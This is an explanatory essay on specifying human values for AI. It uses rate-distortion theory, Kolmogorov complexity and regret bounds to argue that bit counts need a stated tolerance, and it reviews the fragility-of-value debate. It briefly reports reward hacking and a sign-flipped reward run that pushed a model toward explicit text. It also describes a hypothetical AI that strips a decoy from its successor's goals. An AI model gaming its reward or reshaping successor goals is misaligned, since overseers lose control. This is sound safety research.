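# How precisely human values must be specified: bits, tolerance and the fragility of value

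## Values, specifications and bits

Specifying human values means describing what people consider good in a form that an artificial agent can act on. AI safety researchers study this problem because an agent pursues the description it has, including its designers' mistakes, and a more capable agent pursues those mistakes more effectively. One recurring question is how much information the description must contain, and people have offered answers in bits and bytes. Any such answer depends on how far the description can stray from what people value before the result becomes unacceptable. The rate-distortion function from information theory expresses this trade-off exactly, giving the fewest bits needed for each permitted level of error.

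A "value specification" is any description of what is good that an agent can act on. It might be a mathematical function, a reward model (a program trained to score an AI system's behavior) or a written text.

### Utility functions and proxies

Economists and decision theorists usually represent what an agent wants by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the agent is unsure which outcome an action will bring, it weights each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Adding ten to every number, or doubling every number, doesn't change these choices, so two different functions can describe the same preferences. Two functions must therefore be put on a common scale before we can measure how far apart they are. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*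 (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of its models by assigning 0 to the worst imaginable outcome and 1 to the best.

The true value function scores outcomes as the people concerned would score them. Nobody has written it down, and it may not exist, since people disagree with each other and contradict themselves. Researchers assume it exists when they model the problem, because they need something to compare a specification against. The value function that an agent pursues in its place is called a proxy.

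Designers end up with proxies partly because nobody can list every circumstance in advance, a difficulty that Cross and colleagues compare to drafting contracts. Observing people is not enough either. Cross and colleagues cite a proof that behavior alone does not reveal the preferences of an agent who is less than fully rational. For example, a chess player's losing moves are consistent with wanting to win and playing badly, or with wanting to lose and playing well. A common workaround is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank an AI system's responses and the system then trains toward the kind they ranked higher. The result captures only what the rankings revealed about the responses the raters saw, and Cross and colleagues describe it as a partial encoding of human values.

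A partial encoding may be good enough, but sometimes it is not. Researchers have documented many cases of reward hacking, where a system scores well on a faulty reward by doing something its designers never wanted. The problem also arises outside AI. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses conditions under which maximizing a proxy utility function does harm, and suggests that these conditions pose a problem for applying decision theory.

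### Regret

Regret puts a number on the harm. It is the true value of the best available choice minus the true value of the choice the agent made. If U is the true value function, x* the available outcome that U ranks highest, and y the outcome that the proxy ranks highest, then

regret = U(x*) − U(y).

Suppose a town lets an agent decide what to build on an empty site. The table lists three options, with their true values and their scores on three proxies.

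| | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Park | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Parking lot | 1 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Agent builds | housing | park | parking lot | housing |
| Regret | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Proxy A slightly overrates the park and underrates housing, and the town loses 3. Proxy B gets two of its three scores exactly right, but the third is far too high, perhaps because its designers counted daily visits to the site. The town loses 9, the most it could lose. Proxy C gets every score wrong and ranks the parking lot above the park, but the town loses nothing because housing still scores highest.

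So the number of wrong entries in a proxy is a poor predictor of regret. Regret also depends on which options are available. If local rules forbade parking lots, an agent with Proxy B would build the housing, and its regret would be zero.

### Bits and entropy

The bit comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and treated the actual message as one selected from a set of possible messages. A value specification similarly selects one value function from all those that people might have had.

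One bit is the amount of information that cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half. Picking out one of eight equally likely candidates takes three bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions narrow the eight to four, then two, then one. For N equally likely candidates, it takes log₂ N bits. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates a description can tell apart, so thirty bits are enough for about a billion. A byte is eight bits.

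Candidates are seldom equally likely, and a good description exploits that. Say the agent's designers believe that the town holds one of four value functions, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They ask first about the likeliest, then about the next. Half the time one question settles the matter, a quarter of the time it takes two, and in the remaining quarter it takes three. The average is 1.75 questions, where four equally likely candidates would have needed 2. Shannon's entropy is the general form of this average:

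H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain. It is largest, at log₂ N, when all N are equally likely. No way of asking that always finds the right answer can use fewer questions on average.

Entropy therefore depends on what the recipient already knows. An agent that has learned much about people from other sources starts with fewer likely candidates and needs fewer bits to find the right one. For a similar reason, a written statement of values holds much less information than its length suggests. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50 percent, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters.

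A second measure, Kolmogorov complexity, does not use probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define an object's Kolmogorov complexity as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first ten thousand digits of π look random but also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

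No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, though ordinary compression software gives a usable upper estimate. The measure also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long strings, but Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a figure for one particular object means little on its own. Anyone who gives a figure in bits for the Kolmogorov complexity of human values should therefore specify the language, or at least describe what the machine reading the description already contains.

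When data come from a probability distribution that a computer can calculate, the distribution's entropy is roughly the average Kolmogorov complexity of the data. Both measure *lossless* description, from which the recipient can rebuild the original exactly.

### Exact and lossy descriptions

Shannon described the basic problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately," and an approximation is enough for many purposes. A lossy description is shorter because it permits some error.

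A small color picture of 73,242 pixels takes 219,726 bytes to record in full, at three bytes per pixel, one for each primary color. Lossless compression typically cuts a color photograph to about half its size. The JPEG format, which is lossy, shrinks files much more. At a medium setting, this picture takes 9,407 bytes, about 4 percent of the original, and most viewers would notice little difference. At the lowest setting, it takes 1,523 bytes, and the leaves are almost unrecognizable.

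Most of the saving comes from rounding. The software divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rewrites each block as 64 numbers, some for its broad tones and others for its fine detail. It divides each number by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a step of 16, for instance, −415 becomes −26. The recipient's software multiplies back and gets −416, an error of one. The steps for fine detail are usually larger, so many of those numbers round to zero and take up almost no space. Increasing the step sizes makes the file smaller but the picture worse.

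The number of bytes the photograph needs, then, depends on how good the copy must be. It also depends on what the copy is for. A compressed picture that looks fine on a screen can give poor results when a program traces the edges of the objects in it.

### The argument from the complexity of value

The size of a value specification matters because of the following argument that AI is hard to make safe. Human values contain a lot of information, because people care about many different things and no short rule generates them all. If a specification lacks some of that information, an agent acting on it will bring about a future that people would find bad or worthless. Human values are therefore hard to specify, and a designer who gives a powerful agent a simple goal will almost certainly get a bad result.

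Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article edited by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others (2016), gives the fullest statement of the first step. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. An agent that cared only about happiness might grant people some freedom as a means to it. With enough power, the agent would find a more effective way to produce happiness, such as creating a great many brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer grant the freedom.

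The article then describes a hypothetical conversation in which someone explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more correction, a person living in a simulation. When told that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers did not imply, and Arbital's term for this is intrinsic complexity.

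The article argues that no clever principle will shorten the list, because most strings of 1,000 bytes have no appreciably shorter description. This counting argument applies to human values only if they resemble a randomly chosen string, and some things that look complicated, such as the digits of π, have short descriptions. The article calls its conclusion an expectation and concedes that there is no central demonstration. It also limits its claim to goals that designers write out in full, so it does not rule out that an instruction to learn what people want might be short.

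The second step requires a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as acceptable. A specification that lacks some information differs from the true value function, but whether it fails depends on the tolerance. In the town's case, Proxy A fails if the town will accept a regret of at most 2, and passes if the town will accept 3. Arbital doesn't fix a tolerance. Its conclusion concerns "an adequate amount of value," which it glosses as 90 percent of the potential value "or even 20%," and its formal statement requires only "enough of the possible value." These thresholds are very different, and the first step gives no basis for choosing between them. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest exact description, and something with a long exact description can have a short adequate one, as the photograph does.

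### Two intuitions about near misses

A near miss is a proxy that comes close to the true value function by some stated measure. The essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* guesses that human values would fill between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes, and asks how bad it would be to get 99.9 percent of those values right.

Some think that getting values slightly wrong would hardly be bad at all. *But exactly how complex and fragile* compares values to faces. Someone describing a face in words may well forget to mention nostrils, and the standard examples of failed values, such as a future whose designer forgot to require consciousness, involve the same kind of omission. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces also gets them slightly wrong, but what it produces is usually still very much a face. Values learned from data might be off in the same harmless way. The future they led to could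 be a "wondrous utopia," if not the best one people could have devised with thousands of years to plan it.

Others think a near miss would be disastrous, as in Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile. Arbital illustrates the thesis by imagining that 1,000 bytes could specify exactly what makes a life worthwhile. An agent with 950 of those bytes might create none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it. If the missing 50 bytes were the ones that require somebody to be conscious and experience the life, the agent would fill the future with lives that are excellent in every other respect but that nobody experiences.

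## Why a bit count needs a stated tolerance

One of the savings in transmission that Shannon listed in 1948 was "due to the nature of the final destination of the information." A recipient who can accept an approximate copy needs fewer bits. In 1959 Shannon introduced the theory that determines how many fewer, according to the survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Its rate-distortion function gives a different number of bits for each tolerance, so we can't say how many bits human values contain without first choosing a tolerance.

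### The rate-distortion function

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, set out the standard definition. It starts with a source X, the thing to be described, and a probability for each form that X might take. For our purposes X is the true value function. The reproduction X̂ is what the recipient ends up with, here the proxy that the agent pursues. A distortion measure d(x, x̂) assigns a number, zero or higher, to having x̂ in place of x. The tolerance D is a limit on the average distortion. Then

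R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to the average of d(X, X̂) being at most D.

The minimum runs over every way of producing X̂ from X. I(X; X̂) is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X̂ reduces uncertainty about X. In the town example, the four possible value functions had an entropy of 1.75 bits. If learning the proxy reduces that to 0.75 bits, the proxy carries one bit about the town's values.

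Suppose the designers want an agent to know the town's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, where each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and none gives a clue to another. The distortion is the share of answers the agent gets wrong. An exact copy takes 100 bits. If the designers accept an average of 11 wrong answers, they could use 78 bits to send 78 answers and have the agent toss a coin for the other 22, getting about half of those wrong. But R(D), the minimum for that distortion, is only about 50 bits.

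The better method uses a codebook, a numbered list of complete answer sheets that the designers and the agent both hold. The designers find a sheet close enough to the town's and send its number. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, about 2 to the power nH(δ) sheets with n answers differ from a given sheet in at most a fraction δ of places, where H(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.11, H(δ) is almost exactly one half, so each sheet in the codebook stands in for about 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sheets. The codebook therefore needs about 2⁵⁰ entries, and an entry's number takes 50 bits.

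Shannon proved that any code for n independent copies of a source needs at least n × R(D) bits, and that codes can get arbitrarily close to this minimum when n is large enough. Short lists need slightly more bits per copy. Human values need to be described only once, so a real description of them might need more than R(D) bits.

R(D) never rises as D grows, because any description that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one. It is also convex, meaning that the curve between any two points never goes above the straight line joining them, because designers can always mix two methods. For example, they could send half of the 100 answers exactly and leave the agent to guess the rest, which gives 25 wrong answers for 50 bits. The best method for 25 wrong answers can't need more bits than that, and it needs only 19.

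The curve of required bits against tolerance is convex, so it falls fastest near zero tolerance. Allowing one wrong answer in 100 saves 8 bits, while going from 49 wrong answers to 50 saves almost nothing.

Whatever the tolerance, the number of bits required is at most the source's entropy. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) give this bound as R(D) ≤ R(0) ≤ H(X) in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*. They study an agent learning about an unfamiliar environment. Learning exactly which environment it is in could take prohibitively many bits, so they have the agent aim for a good-enough approximation. The distortion measure can reflect what the approximation is for. Arumugam and Van Roy, for example, base theirs on regret.

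### Ten value weights

Each of the 100 answers was either right or wrong. Many models of values instead use weights, which are numbers for how much housing, quiet or green space counts, and a weight can be wrong by a little or a lot. Suppose the town's values consist of ten weights, measured in points. Before learning anything about this town, the designers expect each weight to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation σ of 16 points. The weights are independent, and distortion is measured as squared error.

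The rate-distortion function then has a simple formula, which *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026), a paper about memory for AI agents, gives as

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per weight, for D between 0 and σ².

| Tolerance D per weight | Typical error | Bits per weight | Bits for ten weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | 16 points | 0 | 0 |
| σ²/4 | 8 points | 1 | 10 |
| σ²/16 | 4 points | 2 | 20 |
| σ²/1024 | half a point | 5 | 50 |
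| 0 | none | infinitely many | infinitely many |

The typical error is the square root of D, and each additional bit per weight halves it. In the top row, the agent needs no message because guessing the average for every weight already meets the tolerance.

Every row of the table describes the same town with the same values, so a report that those values "contain 20 bits" and a report that they contain 50 could both be right.

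These figures are also lower bounds. The natural one-bit code for a weight records whether it is above or below average, which leaves an average squared error of about 0.36σ². Reducing the error to 0.25σ² at the same one bit per weight requires a codebook that encodes many weights together.

The bottom row is infinite because an exact real number has endless digits. Most of them hardly matter. The essay *On the digit game* imagines someone estimating a number between 0 and 1 one decimal digit at a time, and works out that a mistake in the third digit can cost ten trillion times as much as a mistake in the sixteenth. (A phone number is different, since one wrong digit anywhere reaches a stranger.)

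### A tolerance for the worst case

If a method describes 999 possible towns well and gets one badly wrong, its average distortion may still be low. A designer who wants a guarantee can instead set a limit on the error in every case. The usual symbol for this worst-case tolerance is ε.

The number of bits needed for a given tolerance ε is Kolmogorov's ε-entropy. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov first defined it to study which functions of three or more variables can be built from other functions. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959) treats it at length. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* defines it as the logarithm of the smallest number of pieces, each at most 2ε across, that cover the set of possibilities. A description then only has to name the piece that contains the true value function. The agent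 adopts the middle of that piece and, in simple cases like the next one, is never off by more than ε.

Take ten weights again, each now somewhere between −1 and 1, and require every weight to be right to within ε. Cutting each weight's range into intervals of length 2ε gives 1/ε intervals. With d weights there are (1/ε)ᵈ combinations, so the description takes

d × log₂(1/ε) bits.

Specifying ten weights takes 10 bits at a tolerance ε of 1/2, 20 bits at 1/4 and 50 bits at 1/32. This calculation requires only the set of possible value functions and a way to measure the distance between them, with no probabilities.

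The bit count also depends on how we measure distance. If the tolerance instead limits the straight-line distance between the two lists of ten weights, small errors on many weights add up. For that case, the lecture notes *2.2. Entropy* (2021) give an upper limit of (√d/ε + 1)ᵈ pieces, where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance. With ten weights and a tolerance of 1/32, that is at most about 67 bits.

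Both calculations assume that values can be described by a fixed list of weights. If they can't, precision can require many more bits. Suppose the designers need to specify a curve, such as how good life is at each possible length of the working week, and they know in advance only that it never rises or falls too steeply. They can divide the curve into small steps and record whether it goes up or down at each one. Halving ε halves the length of each step, which roughly doubles the number of bits, whereas with ten weights it added only ten bits.

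### When there is only one object

R(D) averages over a population of possible sources, but it is unclear what that population would be for human values, since there is only one human species with one history. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, call the source distribution that the classical theory requires "elusive" even for ordinary data.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi use Kolmogorov complexity to define the rate, the number of bits needed to describe an object x within a tolerance δ. The rate is the length of the shortest program that produces an object within distance δ of x. When δ is zero and only x itself is close enough, the rate is the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of x.

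One experiment shows how much the bit counts for exact and approximate descriptions can differ. Researchers added random noise to a simple black-and-white picture of a cross and used compression software to estimate Kolmogorov complexity. An exact description of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits, nearly all of which recorded noise. The best description of about 250 bits reproduced the clean cross with only three wrong pixels, even though the search had worked from the noisy picture.

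Human values may also contain noise from moods, slips, and answers people would take back the next day, and an exact bit count would include this noise. The experimenters knew what the clean cross looked like because they had drawn it, but nobody has a clean copy of human values to check against. People who think value is fragile will also deny that the fine detail is noise.

The curve for a single object also need not be convex. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that it can take almost any shape that never rises, within a limit on how steeply it falls. One of their examples, scaled to a string of a million binary digits, needs about 732,000 bits for an exact description. It needs about 82,000 bits whether a sixth or a third of the digits may be wrong. So we can't assume that relaxing the tolerance on human values would reduce the bit count steadily, because it could make almost no difference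 over long stretches.

### What has to be fixed

The claim that "human values contain N bits" means nothing until someone states which values were possible, what the receiver already knew, how to measure error and how much error is acceptable.

The bit count depends on the prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible value function before anyone describes the true one. Picking out one town's values from those of similar towns takes fewer bits than picking them out from every goal a mind could have. A worst-case count doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires a set of possible value functions. The single-object version of the count requires a choice of programming language instead of a prior.

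The receiver's prior knowledge can change the figure just as much. Suppose the agent has read enough about towns like this one to narrow the standard deviation of each weight from 16 points to 4. Describing the weights with a typical error of half a point then takes 30 bits instead of 50, and allowing a typical error of 4 points takes no bits instead of 20. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity accounts for prior knowledge when describing a single object x. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer is also given some other data y.

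The receiver's computing power matters too. A comment on the LessWrong post *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* says that human values are not particularly simple under realistic limits on computation, but that "just a few bits" would be enough to work them out with infinite computing power, because simple physical laws ultimately generate the data from which people learn their values. No real agent could do this, but the comment shows that the same values can have a very short description for one receiver and a long one for another.

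*Toward Goal-Oriented Communication* notes that the choice of distortion measure significantly affects the whole rate-distortion function. Changing the measure raised the count for ten weights from 50 bits to 67, for example. The tolerance then picks out one point on the curve.

A complete statement gives the agent's starting uncertainty and the error allowed. For example, an agent that expects each of ten weights to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 points needs at least 20 bits to bring the typical error down to 4 points. The shorter claim that "values contain 20 bits" omits both, so it can't be judged true or false.

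Some recent work on AI includes the tolerance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on the mutual information between the true reward function and a safe substitute for it. The bound depends on a stated safety threshold and on how likely a well-informed agent would be to bring about a given outcome if it tried.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) models a human with limited capacity and a much more capable AI. The number of bits needed to align them is a fixed minimum plus an amount that grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), much as with the ten weights. The paper presents this as a prediction about the form of the relationship and gives no figure for any actual person and AI system. It also notes that a person's choice of the better of two responses conveys at most one bit. At that rate, a 50-bit description takes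 at least 50 comparisons.

### Exact descriptions of finite length

Someone might object that we need a tolerance only because we are using real numbers. A computer stores a value function in a finite number of bits, and a brain is presumably finite too, so an exact description would have a definite length without any stated tolerance. Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* makes a claim of this kind when it says that humans have many values and therefore "high Kolmogorov complexity."

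The reply is right that the exact length can be finite, but the exact length is the bit count at a tolerance of zero. It is the left end of the curve and a useful upper limit, since no looser tolerance can require more bits. It doesn't show how quickly the curve falls after that. The noisy cross had an exact length of 3,100 bits, but 250 were enough for nearly everything anyone would want from the picture.

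The length of an exact description also includes bits for distinctions that make no difference. Storing the ten weights in the common 64-bit format takes 640 bits, but 50 could reduce the typical error to half a point. Most of the remaining bits record distant decimal places. Doubling all ten weights would change the stored values but none of the agent's choices, yet an exact description needs extra information to distinguish the two versions. A distortion measure that treated them as identical would give a lower bit count, even at zero tolerance.

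### "10 bits short"

In *Open Thread June 2010 Part 3* (2010), commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about what it means to approximate human values. The exchange began when one commenter doubted that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Another, timtyler, replied that genes and culture contain a lot of information, but that a simple instruction to have as many grandchildren as possible would come fairly close to the values of humans or any other creature.

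SilasBarta disagreed, arguing that species propagate in very different ways, so the description would also have to cover human genes, the early environment and humans' exact place in history. Timtyler answered that the aim was only to approximate, so details such as one man's favorite jam hardly matter. Timtyler also argued that the machine would live in the same world as the people whose values it was to have, so nobody would need to describe that world to it. SilasBarta thought this would help with adding a second person's values once the machine had the first person's, but not with getting the first person's.

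SilasBarta and Timtyler disagreed partly about what the receiver knows and partly about the tolerance. SilasBarta counted an approximation as anything within "10 or so bits" of the truth, and guessed that the grandchildren rule was about 500 bits away. Timtyler objected that ten bits is hardly a message, barely a couple of typed characters. SilasBarta explained that he meant ten bits short of the full message, such as 100 bits where full accuracy would take 110. Such a message would leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely candidates, one of them correct.

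This tolerance has a distortion measure behind it, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi call list distortion. The description is a list that contains the right answer, and the distortion is the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 1,024 candidates has a distortion of 10. But the measure depends only on how many candidates are left. An agent has to act on one of them, and how much harm that does depends on what the candidates are.

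For example, a full description of the ten weights between −1 and 1 uses five bits per weight, or 50 bits in total, and gives each weight to within 1/32. The table shows three ways to leave out ten of those bits.

| Missing bits | Candidates left | How far apart two candidates can be |
|---|---|---|
| The last bit of every weight | 1,024 | 1/16 on each weight |
| The first bit of every weight | 1,024 | 1 on each weight |
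| All five bits of two weights | 1,024 | almost 2 on those two weights, 0 on the other eight |

In the first case, the agent can pick any candidate and be nearly right about everything. In the second, it doesn't know whether any of the ten things is good or bad. In the third, it knows eight weights as well as before but knows nothing about the other two, which might matter most.

Being 500 bits short can likewise be harmless. The medium-quality JPEG from the previous section is about 100,000 bytes shorter than a typical lossless copy, and most viewers would hardly notice the difference. If SilasBarta's 1,024 candidates differ only in how Jim ranks his jams, it matters little which one the agent acts on. But even one missing bit can do great harm. If half of the candidates leave out the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the future, an agent that picks at random has an even chance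 of building a future that nobody experiences.

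## Measuring the distance between two sets of values

Counting missing bits is one way to measure how far a specification is from the true values, but the count doesn't depend on whether those bits concern jam or consciousness. When someone warns that an AI with "slightly wrong" values would be a disaster, "slightly" could refer to the text of the specification, the numbers in it, the cases it gets wrong or the harm it does. A specification can be close to the true values on one of these measures and far from them on another.

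Suppose the town's agent must now choose among 1,000 plans, whose true values run in even steps from 0 to 10. The table compares four proxies. The first puts a minus sign in front of every true value. The second gives 999 plans their true values but scores the worst plan at 11. The third scores every plan half a point too high or too low, at random. The fourth doubles every true value.

| Proxy | Change to the text | Pairs of plans ranked wrongly | Average error | Largest error | Regret |
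|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign | one character | 100% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| One bad entry | one score | 0.2% | 0.011 | 11 | 10 |
| Noise | every score | about 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 1 |
| Doubling | one factor | 0% | 5 | 10 | 0 |

None of the other columns puts the four proxies in the same order as regret does.

The town cares about regret, but regret describes a single choice from a single set of options. Designers also can't observe it until they let the agent choose, and by then it may be too late. They need a distance that they can measure beforehand and that predicts regret.

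### A dropped minus sign

*Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a negative sign in front of a value specification is essentially a one-bit change, yet it produces the worst possible optimized outcome. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) similarly worries that an AI that optimizes the true value function V is close in design space to one that optimizes −V, and that in a badly designed system, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit could turn the first into the second.

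Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals: an extreme dislike of some trivial event, such as a particular string being written on paper. If the sign of the AI's goals were flipped, it would then fill the universe with paper bearing that string instead of with suffering. He rejects the simple version because the AI would notice that the decoy was the only reason anyone would cause the event, and would leave it out of its successor's goals.

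A milder accident of this kind has already happened. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training run at OpenAI in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the output close to ordinary language. Because human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they didn't discover the problem until training had finished.

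Still, the size of an edit depends on how the designers wrote the specification. If they had stored the town's values as a long list of preferences (housing over park, park over parking lot), reversing them would mean changing every line. Yudkowsky also notes that a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34, and nobody worries about it because engineers just try to prevent the error. Edit distance suits typos, bugs and damaged memory, but it has little to do with values learned from data, because errors in learning aren't usually single-character changes.

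### Errors in the parameters

The parameters of a specification are the numbers inside it, such as the weight on green space. *Formalizing the fragility of values* says that small changes to parameters usually have small effects, as when the loss curves smoothly around the best point. If people want a room at 20 degrees and the loss is the square of the difference from 20, an agent that aims for 20.5 degrees loses 0.25, and one that aims for 20.1 loses 0.01.

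Suppose an agent has to dock a boat, and the result is worth 1 within a meter of the right spot and 0 everywhere else. If the agent's target is three meters off and it stops within a meter of that target, it is still at least two meters from the right spot, so the result is worth 0. For rewards that are zero almost everywhere, *Bounding Goodhart's Law* describes giving high value to the wrong things as bad, but giving the wrong value to the right things as "not too bad."

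An error in the parameters matters through the errors it causes in the scores of options the agent can reach, so the range of those options matters too. Suppose a plan's value is a weighted sum of ten features, and each estimated weight is within 0.01 of its true value. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, no plan's score is off by more than 0.1. But if the agent can push one feature up to 1,000, an error of 0.01 in that feature's weight can put a score off by 10.

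### A proxy that is close everywhere

If the errors in those scores are small enough everywhere, the agent can't do much harm. Let U be the true value function and V a proxy that never differs from U by more than ε on any available option. Let x* be the best option according to U, and let y be the option the agent takes, which scores highest on V.

1. The proxy overrates y by at most ε, so U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε.
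2. The agent chose y, so V(y) ≥ V(x*).
3. The proxy underrates x* by at most ε, so V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − ε.

Together these give U(y) ≥ U(x*) − 2ε, which means that the regret is at most 2ε.

The loss can reach the full 2ε. If housing worth 10 and a park worth 8 both score 9, then ε is 1, and an agent that breaks the tie in favor of the park loses 2. But the bound doesn't depend on how many options there are or how hard the agent searches, so even an arbitrarily powerful maximizer loses no more than 2ε. For an agent that collects rewards over time, an error of up to ε in each step's reward gives a bound of 2ε per step, so the total loss can grow with the number of steps.

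The argument also works with a weaker assumption. The proxy must not underrate the best option by much or overrate any option by much, but it can underrate bad options by any amount. For example, the town would be no worse off if the proxy scored the parking lot at minus a million.

### Approximation and generalization

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay about value fragility used the 2ε bound to argue that Goodhart problems concern generalization, not approximation. Maximizing a proxy works if the proxy is roughly right everywhere, and fails only if there are places where it isn't. In a standard example, the British offered a reward for dead snakes to get rid of them, and people started farming snakes. Rewarding dead snakes was a fair approximation of what the British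 wanted when people caught wild snakes, but not when they farmed them.

The commenter is right about the mathematics, but there may be no real proxy that is close everywhere. A reader who replied to *Bounding Goodhart's Law* called such uniform bounds "very unrealistic." Designers can check a proxy only on a sample of cases, which tells them its average error or how often it is wrong. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to judging reward functions by a test set because it shows only that a function is accurate on cases like those tested, and optimizing the function moves the agent to other cases.

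A small average error therefore gives no comparable guarantee. If the average error over N equally weighted options is D, the errors add up to N × D. All of that could fall on one option, so the regret can also be as large as N × D. With a million options, an average error of 0.00001 still allows a loss of 10. The agent is also likely to pick a badly overrated option because it takes the one with the highest score, whereas a random choice would probably miss it.

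Counting wrong judgments has the same weakness. Developers of language models mostly evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of output pairs that the model ranks correctly. By that standard, the proxy with one bad entry is 99.8 percent accurate and the noisy one about 95 percent, yet the town loses everything under the first. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world no limit on the rate of disagreement, however strict, rules out a catastrophic proxy.

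### Turner and Wentworth on what fragility depends on

The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth disagreed about how to state the problem, in an exchange that began with Turner's review of Katja Grace's essay comparing values to faces. Turner thought people were debating whether value is fragile without realizing that fragility is a measure of sensitivity: how much worse the outcome gets for people when the goals of a system's key actors change a little, given the system's starting state and dynamics. By dynamics, Turner meant everything about the situation except the goals being varied. Someone who pictures a single utility maximizer taking over quickly will say value is fragile, while someone who pictures many partly aligned systems, with incentives that stop anything from going too wrong, will say it isn't. They can disagree even if they measure the distance between values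 in the same way.

Wentworth wanted to separate the question of fragility from the dynamics of any particular scenario, so that people could answer it once and reuse the answer. He proposed first asking under which distances human values are fragile, and then working out which distance matters in each scenario. If one AI takes over, the relevant distance probably depends on which things that AI treats as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as close if they are about equally profitable.

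Wentworth suggested defining value functions over states of the world and treating the dynamics as a constraint on which states the agent can reach. The question is then which changes to the value function still lead to a nearly best reachable state, under fairly general constraints. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind. Wentworth added a rough picture in which true value falls steeply in some directions around the best state and hardly at all in others. If the constraints allow movement only in the flat directions, a wrong value function does little damage.

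Turner is right that the same proxy can do very different amounts of harm. If an agent using the proxy with one bad entry picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans, the expected loss falls from 10 to about 1.

Gradual training can also change the result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model of policy gradient, the usual method for training language models on rewards. They prove that if a proxy is wrong only about outputs that were very improbable at the start, training on it for a given time has nearly the same result as training on the true reward. But the guarantee requires exponentially lower starting probabilities as training gets longer. They also find that scoring mediocre outputs too low can help by stopping a model from getting stuck on them.

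Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be arbitrarily slower to improve a language model than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This happens when the accurate reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to produce.

The 2ε bound, on the other hand, is the kind of result Wentworth was asking for. A proxy that is close on every option is also close on any smaller set of options, so the bound holds whatever constraints the world imposes. If the agent settles for an option whose proxy score is within δ of the maximum, its regret is at most 2ε + δ.

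A distance that ignores the dynamics can sometimes show that a near miss is safe, but it can't show that one is ruinous. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that no distance between reward functions can put a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments. Their example is a world that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. All behavior does equally well there, so even the worst values cause no regret. Anyone who says that a near miss is ruinous therefore also has to say something about the world and the agent.

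### Differences that cost nothing

The doubled proxy had a largest error of 10 but a regret of zero. A good distance should not depend on positive rescaling, added constants or any other difference that never affects a choice.

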